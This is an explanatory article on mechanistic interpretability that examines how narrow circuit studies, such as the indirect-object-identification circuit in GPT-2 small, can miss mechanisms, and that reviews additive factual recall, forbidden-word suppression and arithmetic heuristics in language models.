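# Limits of narrow circuit analysis: how studying a few components can miss mechanisms of model behaviour

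## What a circuit study does and where it can be narrow

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the computation inside a trained neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. Much of their work consists of circuit studies, in which they pick one behaviour of a model, such as completing a certain type of sentence, and look for a small set of internal parts that produces it. These parts and the connections between them are called the circuit. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the usual procedure in five steps. Researchers define a task and collect prompts for it, choose what to count as a part of the network, find the parts that matter for the task, work out what each one does through repeated hypothesis and experiment, and then test the whole circuit against the model.

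A circuit can pass those tests and still leave out some of what the model does to get its answer. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) called this a limitation of "narrow circuit analysis". Their example was one of the best-known circuit studies, which concerns a sentence about Mary and John.

### Inside a transformer

The models discussed here are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream then passes through a series of layers. In each layer, several components read the stream, and each computes a vector and adds it to the stream. A component can cancel what is already there only by adding a vector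 that offsets it. After the last layer, the stream is therefore the sum of the starting vector and every component's output.

The components are attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position and converts the match scores into weights. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors at those positions, which it adds to the information at the current position. An MLP block transforms the information at a single position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block.

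To make its prediction, the model rescales the stream at the last position and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which gives one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another function then turns the logits into probabilities. These depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit changes no probability. Because the stream is a sum and the matrix step is linear, each logit can be split into contributions from single components, apart from a complication with the rescaling. This method is called direct logit attribution. It measures how much a head directly raises or lowers the logit for "Mary", but not the head's effect through later components.

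### Ablation and patching

To find out how a component affects a model's answer, researchers have to interfere with the computation. In an ablation, they replace the component's output during a run and see how the answer changes. The crudest replacement is zero. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of sentences about Mary and John, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on a head's average output as a sort of constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes the information that varies across those prompts and keeps what they have in common. For example, if a head outputs some name on every reference prompt, its average still indicates that a name is due, but no longer which name.

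Activation patching replaces a component's value with one from a run on another prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's value with the saved one, and checks how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change. The researcher then repeats this for every other component of interest. Putting values from a corrupted prompt into a normal run (noising) shows which components the behaviour needs. Putting normal values into a corrupted run (denoising) shows which components are enough to restore it.

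Noising and denoising can give different results. If either of two heads can do a job alone, noising one changes nothing because the other still has its normal value, while denoising either one restores the answer. If the job takes both heads, denoising only one doesn't restore the answer, but noising each in turn identifies both. With either method, patching only detects components that behave differently on the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, swapping between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the parts of the model that deal with Merkel and Biden, but misses any that only make the answer a country.

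### The circuit for Mary and John

Wang and colleagues named their task indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. They generated such prompts from 15 templates, in both orders of the two names, using 100 first names and a short list of places and objects. Their main score was the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. It ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

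A simple algorithm would solve this task by finding all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit they found implements this algorithm.

They found it by working backwards from the output, using a refinement of patching they called path patching. Ordinary patching affects everything downstream of the patched component. Path patching changes only the route from one head to a chosen target and holds the other heads at their normal values, which separates the head's direct influence on the target from its influence through other heads. The replacement values came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name repeated and there was no single right answer.

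With the logits as the target, three late heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counting from 0), stood out for raising the logit difference. At the last token, these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To check that they copy what they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed name tokens directly through the heads' weights. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The heads are therefore called "name movers". Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, do the reverse and lower the logit of the name they attend to.

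Wang and colleagues next examined the name movers' queries, which lead these heads to attend to Mary rather than John. Path patching pointed to four heads in layers 7 and 8, and patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention towards John. These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read from the second "John" and pass on two signals, the name itself and the position where it first occurred. Inverting or scrambling the signals separately showed that position has the larger effect. With each signal coded as 1 when intact and −1 when inverted, the logit difference was close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name.

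The heads that detect the repetition come one step earlier in the circuit. Some attend from the second "John" straight to the first. Others, the induction heads, rely on an earlier head that has recorded, at the word after the first "John", that the previous word was "John". The induction heads match the second "John" to that record. Wang and colleagues found the last class when they removed all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the heads in this class took over the copying. The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

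| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | signal the same repetition by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
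| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | take over when the name movers are missing |

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Finding heads one at a time does not show that together they reproduce the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore set three tests for the circuit as a whole, which later studies still use in some form. In these tests, M is the full model, C is the circuit and F is the average logit difference. They ran the circuit alone by mean-ablating every head outside it, using averages from the three-name sentences.

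Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the original 3.56. Later work mostly uses a normalised score:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen measure, often the logit difference, and ∅ is the empty circuit, the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*). The score can also fall below 0 or exceed 1, for instance when the circuit leaves out heads that reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, complain that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc, and they split it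 into two measures. The first measures how well the circuit performs and the second how closely it matches the full model, so a score of 1.2 is good by the first but a fault by the second.

A faithfulness score also depends on the ablation. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured the 26-head circuit again and got 0.956 under mean ablation, but only 0.644 when they filled the rest of the model with values from individual three-name prompts. (Even at 0.956 it reproduced just 15.2% of the model's wrong answers.)

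Completeness is whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the behaviour. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for a job and either is enough. A researcher who finds one of them has a perfectly faithful circuit and half the story. To catch this, Wang and colleagues remove the same heads from the circuit and from the model, and compare. For every subset K of the circuit, the gap

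|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the example, let K be the whole of the circuit that the researcher found. The circuit without K is empty, the model without K still has its other circuit and carries on as before, and the gap is large.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The gap was small when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. They then ran a greedy search, adding heads to K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the definition, which covers every subset. The sets found by the search mixed heads of several classes (one had two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head), and Wang and colleagues could not tell from them what the circuit was missing.

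Minimality tests whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, there must be some set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing the head after removing K clearly changes the circuit's score. For example, the circuit still scores 1.01 without three of the S-inhibition heads, but only 0.24 when 8.10 is also removed. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low, as the difference was about 1% of the model's score for the weakest backup heads.

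Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so a researcher who checked only faithfulness would have stopped there. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a study can seem to have recovered everything when it has found half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones, which may partly explain this result. Removing heads at random or class by class did show that the small circuit was incomplete, because the model's performance held up far better than the circuit's. The full circuit's 13 extra heads made the account more complete, but not fully so, since the greedy search found about equally large gaps in both circuits.

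Later papers often use "completeness" in a weaker sense. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) follows *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues, 2024) in ablating the circuit itself and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. The score is on the same scale as normalised faithfulness, with 0 as the ideal. This is the original test with a single choice of K, the whole circuit. It would catch the case of a model with two separate circuits, but it skips the partial removals on which the IOI circuit failed. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) wanted to prove that their automatically found circuits were complete, but conceded that completeness is hard to test.

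### Four choices that narrow a study

These results all hold for certain prompts, one measure, one kind of component and one model. In the IOI work, each of those choices caused the analysis to miss something.

Every prompt template in the study uses one name once and the other twice. Wang and colleagues also tested prompts in which both names repeat, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the logit difference fell to 1.23. This drop is unsurprising because the circuit works by detecting repetition. But the S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern absent from both the original and the three-name prompts. Wang and colleagues said that their analysis did not extend to it.

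Even inside the templates, one circuit may represent several mechanisms. The usual methods average over all the prompts, and Rai and colleagues point out that this assumes, without a test, that the model handles them all the same way. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to which name comes first, and name mover 9.9 received markedly different signals in each group. Rai and colleagues compared circuits from 21 pairs of IOI variants across three models. In 3 pairs each circuit worked on the other's prompts, in 14 only one of them did, and in 4 neither did.

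The choice of measure also affects what a study can find. The logit difference doesn't change when something raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the measure partly for this reason, and note that it does not register an "is the next token a name?" circuit. Wang and colleagues also recorded the probability of the right name, which averaged only 49%. Most of the remaining probability went to tokens that were neither name, and the logit difference doesn't measure how the model divides probability between names and other tokens. Mean ablation adds to the problem because the reference sentences also stop where a name is due, so the ablated heads can still supply the information that a name comes next. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scored their patches by both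 probability and logit difference, and probability put more weight on the last token of the subject.

Wang and colleagues looked for circuit members only among attention heads because they reasoned that the task depends on moving information between tokens. Their main experiments left the MLP blocks alone, so when they ran "the circuit" by itself, all 12 blocks were still running too. In an appendix, they report that removing any single block after the first made little difference, but removing all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means that the model gave "John" the higher logit. Removing eleven blocks at once may simply break the model, so this does not prove that the blocks do anything specific to IOI. Still, the small effect of removing them one at a time is no reason to ignore them.

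The remaining choice is which model to study. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium and again found a sparse set of heads acting directly on the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names. Circuits can also differ between models of the same size. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small open model, that differed only in their random seed. All ten were 91 to 99% accurate on IOI. He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs at the last token, when copied from another prompt, would switch the model to that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, three needed three, and in the last run the smallest set they found had five. GPT-2 small needs three. Even the number of heads found in any one Pythia run would be wrong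 for most of the others.

### The charge and the reply

Chughtai and colleagues criticise the prompts and the measure used to study IOI. A model that completes the Mary and John sentence has to work out both that the next word should be a name and which name it should be. Together, the templates and logit difference isolate the choice between the names and leave the rest of the behaviour unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues studied factual recall, with prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They tracked the answers suggested by the relation (countries in general) as well as those suggested by the subject, and found several mechanisms that add up to one answer, some of which earlier work had missed. This is good evidence about factual recall, but their argument about IOI is by analogy, and they did not identify the missing circuit.

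They also grant that "which name, given that it is a name" is a legitimate question, provided the researchers are explicit about what they leave unexplained. Wang and colleagues do fairly well by that standard. They listed the MLP blocks among the things they did not understand, reported the failed completeness search, and called their own example narrow. They defended studying it by comparing it to model organisms in biology, where close study of one species helps researchers understand others. Their description of the task is weaker. They say the task is to predict "Mary", but all three tests measure whether the model prefers "Mary" to "John", so a reader who takes the 87% as a share of the stated task will overestimate how much the circuit explains.

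## Several mechanisms adding up to one answer

Chughtai and colleagues based their criticism of the IOI study on their work on factual recall. Other researchers had already explained factual recall as following a single route from the subject to the answer.

### Enrich, pass on, extract

The first half of that account comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's token vectors to obscure what the subject was, then restored one internal value at a time to measure how much of the right answer's probability came back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 on the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token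 brought back up to 6.6 points, and attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve memorised information about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

That leaves open how the model selects one fact out of many. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a window of layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens, which express the relation ("is in the country of"), cut it by 35 to 45% at earlier layers. From these and other experiments, they inferred three steps. Early MLP blocks add many facts about the subject to the representation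 at its last token. Information about the relation then passes to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads there use the relation as a query to extract the matching attribute.

The evidence for enrichment is good. By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 top-ranked tokens at the subject's position were words from Wikipedia passages about that subject, and switching off early MLP blocks reduced this share by about 88%. For extraction, Geva and colleagues converted each attention layer's output into logits and checked whether the model's final answer ranked first. In GPT-2 XL, it did in at least one layer for 68.2% of the queries, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. But if the answer is Italy, a layer that raises the logits of thirty countries, including Italy, would fail this test if it ranked Spain first, even if it added a lot to Italy's logit.

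The noise experiments have a similar gap, because they add noise only to the subject and so miss any component that depends on the relation alone. The blocking experiments detect the relation's influence but don't show what the relation does. Blocking it would remove the query that Geva and colleagues suppose it provides, but would also disable any head that simply reads "country" and raises the logits of countries.

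### Tracing a head's output to the subject or the relation

Chughtai and colleagues looked for such heads in Pythia-2.8b, an open model. They defined two sets of attributes for each prompt. S contains the subject's attributes under any relation, and R contains the attributes that fit the relation for any subject. For "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", S includes "NBA", "Lakers" and "USA", and R includes "tennis" and "golf". The right answer, "basketball", is in both. GPT-4 drafted the lists and the researchers pruned them by hand.

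The model's output suggests that both sets matter. On "The Colosseum is in the country of", Pythia-2.8b ranks "Italy" first, followed by "Albania", a country that does not contain the Colosseum, and "Rome", which is a city rather than a country. On "Tom Brady plays the sport of", "golf" ranks third and "quarterback" fifth.

To find where these logits come from, the researchers used direct logit attribution. Let x be the vector that a head adds to the residual stream at the last position, σ the factor by which the model rescales the stream before the final step, and u(a) the column of the final matrix that belongs to token a. The head's direct contribution to the logit of a is then

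DLA(a) = x · u(a) / σ

The head computed x as a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so its contribution splits in the same way:

DLA(a) = Σₖ Aₖ (vₖ · u(a)) / σ

Here Aₖ is the head's attention weight on token k, and vₖ is what the head would add to the stream if it attended to that token alone. Summing the terms separately over the subject tokens and the relation tokens shows how much of the head's output comes from each group. On the Colosseum prompt, for example, head 23.22 adds 0.96 to the logit of "Italy" from the subject tokens and 0.30 from the relation tokens.

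For each relation, the researchers averaged these two amounts over all the subjects, counting only the contribution to the right answer. They call a head a subject head if the subject's contribution is more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the relation's is more than ten times the subject's, and a mixed head otherwise. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

### Four mechanisms in Pythia-2.8b

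Subject heads read facts from the enriched subject. Some are narrow, such as head 22.17, which raises "basketball" for basketball players but doesn't raise other sports for other people. Others, such as 17.2, raise a whole cluster of facts about a country. Most subject heads raise these facts regardless of the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still adds a good deal to "basketball". Under the three-step account, the relation should prevent this by selecting the attribute. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that behave as that account predicts, all dealing with countries. Head 17.2, for instance, attends more to the subject when the requested attribute is a country or a city.

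Relation heads do the opposite. They attend to words such as "country" and raise many countries at once, the right one about as much as the others. Their output hardly changes with the subject. When the researchers took the five strongest relation heads for "plays the sport of" and swapped their outputs between prompts about different athletes, performance did not fall on average. (On country prompts, one of the two measures fell slightly.)

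Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the relation tokens contribute 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball" through head 22.15. The subject tokens add another 0.40 to "basketball", which puts it first in the head's total. The relation part of a mixed head often favours the right answer by itself, and the researchers think this is because earlier heads have copied facts about the subject to the relation's tokens. They tested this by blocking the copying in 18 combinations of head and prompt. The right answer fell by an average of 167 places in the relation part's ranking, but a single case accounts for nearly all of that. The average fall in the other 17 was about 9 places, so the support for this explanation is weak.

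The fourth mechanism is the MLP blocks at the last token. Their summed output promotes the whole category of answers that fits the relation, but it doesn't promote the correct answer above the others. For "England has the capital city of", the highest-ranked tokens in this output are "Budapest" and "Oslo".

Chughtai and colleagues measured each mechanism's importance in several ways. The table shows each mechanism's share of the right answer's logit over the whole data set, and how much the loss (the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) rose when they cut that mechanism's direct route to the logits.

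| Mechanism | What it raises | Share of the logit | Rise in loss, "is in the country of" | Rise in loss, "plays the sport of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | attributes in S | 18% | 250% | 17% |
| Relation heads | attributes in R | 24% | 710% | 254% |
| Mixed heads | both, favouring the right answer | 27% | 375% | 346% |
| MLP blocks | attributes in R | 30% | 207% | 483% |

The shares leave out several components that lower the right answer's logit. Even so, relation heads and MLP blocks account for more than half of the increase in that logit, although their output barely depends on the subject. The balance varies a lot between relations. For example, removing the relation heads raises the loss on "has the primary macronutrient of" by only 11%.

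### What counts as additive

Every transformer is additive in the sense that its logits are sums of its components' contributions. Chughtai and colleagues use the word more strictly, for mechanisms that meet three conditions. First, several components must each directly raise the mean-centred logit of the right answer (its logit minus the average over the vocabulary). Second, the components must differ in kind, raising clearly different sets of tokens. Third, their contributions must reinforce one another on the right answer, even if some would rank another token first.

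The second condition is meant to exclude a model that merely adds up identical copies. The three name movers in the IOI circuit all copy the same name, so they would probably not count as additive among themselves. The paper gives no threshold for how much mechanisms must differ, so this is a matter of judgement.

One toy example is a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise the multiples of 6, which would not be additive. Or one circuit could add 1 to the score for "true" when the number is even, and another could add 1 when it is a multiple of 3, with a constant 1.5 subtracted from the total. Work on circuit-search algorithms calls this kind of combination an ADDER gate. If the model answers "true" when the score is positive, it does so for 12, which scores 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, but not for 8 or 9, which score −0.5, or for 7, which scores −1.5. A researcher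 who tested the model only on even numbers would find that the multiple-of-3 circuit decided every case, and could easily mistake it for the whole mechanism.

Chughtai and colleagues can only speculate about why a model would work like this. Several shallow computations may be easier for a network to carry out than one long chain. The softmax function may also help, because it exponentiates logits when converting them into probabilities. A token that gets two boosts ends up far ahead of tokens that get one, so small boosts to wrong answers do little harm. They suspect that models tend to use additive solutions in general, which can also be tested on arithmetic.

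### What a logit difference cancels

The choice of measure can hide one of the mechanisms. Suppose a model has only three possible output tokens, "Italy", "Rome" and "Spain". The subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", the relation heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Spain", and nothing else affects the output.

| Heads at work | Italy | Rome | Spain | Probability of Italy | Italy − Spain | Italy − Rome |
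|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.47 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.47 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.79 | 2 | 2 |

With the subject heads alone, the model gives Italy and Rome the same probability, 0.47. Adding the relation heads raises Italy's probability to 0.79. The logit difference between Italy and Spain is 2 in both cases, so a researcher using that metric would conclude that the relation heads do nothing. If the researcher compared Italy with Rome instead, they would attribute the whole difference to the relation heads and miss the subject heads' contribution.

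A component contributes DLA(a) − DLA(b) to the logit difference between tokens a and b, so anything it adds equally to both cancels. This doesn't matter if the component raises all logits equally, because the probabilities stay the same. But if it raises a and b and few other tokens, the probabilities change and the logit difference misses it. Using the mean-centred logit avoids most of this problem. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, adding 2 to the logits of 200 countries raises the average by only 0.008, so the mean-centred logit for "Italy" still rises by 1.992.

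The cancellation is less exact in a real model. Relation heads favour some countries over others whatever the subject is, and this preference remains in the difference for any one pair. It largely averages out over a data set in which Italian subjects are scored against Spain and Spanish subjects against Italy.

In IOI, "Mary" and "John" correspond to Italy and Spain, so the measure hides how the model makes a name more likely than "the" or "it". The known circuit may do part of this, because when the name movers raise "Mary", they also raise it relative to every word that is not a name. A separate set of components therefore need not be responsible. Measuring what each component adds to names that are not in the sentence, such as "Susan", could help settle this. Chughtai and colleagues looked at countries other than Italy in the same way, but did not run this test on IOI.

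### How far the evidence goes

The data set is small, and the researchers chose it to be easy to analyse. They wrote the prompts by hand, 106 by their count, covering ten relations. They needed facts with one clear answer that the model ranked in its top ten, which mostly limited them to categories such as sports, countries and cities. Boosting a whole category also helps most with these relations. It would narrow the possible answers much less for "is the author of", where almost any title could follow.

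Most of the evidence also comes from direct logit attribution, which leaves out effects through later components. The researchers partly checked for these effects by swapping the outputs of relation heads and of MLP blocks between subjects. For some relations, swapping the MLP outputs had a significant effect, which they do not explain. They do not claim to have found every mechanism.

Chughtai and colleagues looked more briefly at GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, on two relations, and found all three types of head in each. But in Pythia-6.9b the relation heads often favoured the right answer. Head 26.6 attended only to the relation and still raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head raised the same sports for every player. So the relation heads in the larger model depend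 on how other heads have processed the subject, and the mechanisms are less independent than in Pythia-2.8b. The researchers expect larger models to have more sophisticated circuits.

There is also a limit to what independent contributions can do. If subject heads and relation heads really worked separately, the logit of attribute a for subject s and relation r would be

logit(s, r, a) = f(s, a) + g(r, a)

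Suppose Ann was born in Paris and died in London, while Bob was born in London and died in Paris. To get both of Ann's cities right, "was born in" must favour Paris over London more strongly than "died in" does, but to get both of Bob's right, it must favour Paris less strongly. No choice of f and g satisfies both conditions, so a model that recalls all four facts must have components that combine subject and relation before they write to the logits. Mixed heads could do this, and so could the few subject heads whose attention depends on the question. No two of the ten relations form a pair like this, so the data can't show how much of factual recall needs such components.

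### Later work on factual recall

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, give the combining step a bigger role in a larger model. They examined 889 prompts such as "Mozart's mother is" in Llama2-7B. The model's internal state at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the state at "Mozart's" is the same whether the next word is "mother" or "father". They argue that lower layers at this position extract features of Mozart that include both "Maria" and "Leopold", and that deeper layers at the relation and last tokens then combine these features with the relation. As expected, the logit difference between the two parents showed no preference at Mozart's position and rose at the later ones. This supports the view that recall happens in several places. It is weaker evidence that the model combines the features with the relation, because a relation head that raised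 the logits of women's names for "mother" would produce the same rise.

Yu and colleagues also found that adding up several mechanisms can produce a wrong answer. On 568 two-step questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the model gave the right person 52.3% of the time and the intermediate person (here, the mother) 42.4% of the time. When it was wrong, it relied more on the position of the first relation, where the upper layers already hold logits for the intermediate person.

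The contributions that add up to an answer can have opposite signs. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025), models asked to list a country's cities first raise the logits of all the answers, including those they have already given, and then lower the logits of the ones they have given. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer model made only of attention heads can recall facts in artificial data similarly, with one head raising every attribute of the requested type and another filtering out those that don't belong to the subject. The proof shows that this scheme can work, but not that trained language models use it.

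*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) cites additive recall as a refinement of the standard picture but does not test it. The paper applies the split by source token to linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal values). A probe using the outputs of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B just before the answer picked the right relation out of five 91% of the time. Accuracy fell to 65% when the probe used only what the heads had taken from the last token of the subject, so much of the information about the relation comes from other tokens. Either relation heads or the query in the three-step account would explain this.

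Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) correct the enrichment step, which Chughtai and colleagues adopted from the earlier papers. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, they repeated the restoration experiments on 17 models. GPT and Llama models fitted the old pattern, but in Qwen-based models early attention layers mattered more than early MLP blocks. Their results partly conflict, since severing those attention layers barely reduced the effect. They blamed the severing method and relied instead on a knockout that sets the outputs to zero, which again pointed to attention.

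In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for minimal sets of layers that have to process the subject before the model can answer. Across 2,000 facts per model, the sets averaged about 6 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and 8 in Qwen3 8B, and many skipped layers in between. For more than 80% of the facts, a second, deeper set also worked, although Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses it in normal runs. In Llama, the finished subject vector was enough by itself for only 55.5% of the facts. The others also needed the subject's state at earlier layers, so enrichment and extraction are not cleanly separate stages.

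These models all have 8 billion parameters or fewer. For larger models, the evidence is mostly behavioural. For example, in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts in their benchmark but failed to recall 25 to 33% without step-by-step thinking.

### A model forbidden to give the answer

*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), by a different team from the IOI study, examines how models hold back a fact. The team told Llama-2 chat models to answer truthfully in a single word but never to say a forbidden word, then gave them prompts such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". Forbidding "California" makes the two instructions conflict, while forbidding "Florida" does not. On average, forbidding the right answer lowered its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with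 forbidding a wrong one.

The researchers counted 1,057 components in the 7-billion-parameter model: 1,024 attention heads, 32 MLP blocks and the starting vector. They took each component's output at the last token from a run with the right answer forbidden and put it into a run with a wrong answer forbidden, leaving the other components' outputs unchanged. They ranked the components by how much this lowered the log-odds of the right answer, a measure that compares it with every other token and so avoids the cancellation described above. They then patched in the components together, starting with the highest-ranked. The first 35 (28 heads and 7 MLP blocks) were enough to match the suppression from all 1,057. It took 36 components in the 13-billion model and 34 in the 70-billion model.

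The other 1,022 components have a total effect of roughly zero, but some of them push the forbidden answer up. Like most of the evidence from Pythia, the ranking covers only direct effects.

The 35 components work in different ways. The strongest, head 18.9, places 57% of its attention on the forbidden word and lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The twelfth-ranked head places just 0.04% of its attention on the forbidden word and has only a weak tendency to suppress what it attends to. Head 19.13 scores higher than the twelfth-ranked head on both measures but is not among the 35. Studying head 18.9 alone would miss this variety and suggest that the model simply finds the forbidden word and suppresses it. The researchers could not fully explain what determines where even one of the suppressing heads attends, after what they call a moderate amount of effort.

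The researchers found that some heads follow crude rules. Head 27.29, for example, tends to attend to "California" whether or not it is the forbidden word. When the forbidden word is "floor", the model normally completes the Golden Gate prompt with "California" 96.3% of the time. When the researchers changed the instructions to describe the model as an assistant "from California", this fell to 17.7% and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Replacing the top suppressing head's output with its value from the normal run made "California" the top answer again, but only at 37.3%, so other components caused most of the drop.

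## Arithmetic by many partial rules

In arithmetic, researchers have found contributors to the answer that are much smaller and more numerous than the whole heads and MLP blocks that contribute in factual recall. An MLP block consists of neurons, about 14,000 per layer in Llama 3 8B. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number. In 2024 and 2025, three groups explained how language models add two numbers. One described a large set of simple rules, another rotations around circles, and the third two parallel paths.

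### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic by a general procedure or from memory. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on bare prompts such as "226 - 68 =", covering all four basic operations. Using patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the middle and upper layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, this circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96.

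They then patched neurons one at a time and found that keeping about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, was enough for high faithfulness. When they plotted these neurons' activations against the two operands, many showed a recognisable pattern. Some neurons fire when one operand is even or lies in a certain range, others when the result lies in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder. On "226 - 68 =", for instance, a neuron in layer 24 fires because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Many such neurons each raise the logit of "158" a little, and together they make it the top prediction. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". For 36 + 59, 95 is the only number that would fit both a rule for sums in the nineties and a rule for sums ending in 5.

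To classify the neurons, they wrote a program that compared the prompts on which a neuron fired most strongly with the prompts that each rule covers. It counted an overlap of more than 60% as a match, and found a rule for 91% of the 3,200 neurons examined per operation. This is a fairly loose standard, so the ablations are stronger evidence. Setting all the neurons of one type to zero lowered accuracy on the prompts covered by that rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other prompts. Accuracy did not fall further partly because other rules still supported the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the prompt brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered it far less.

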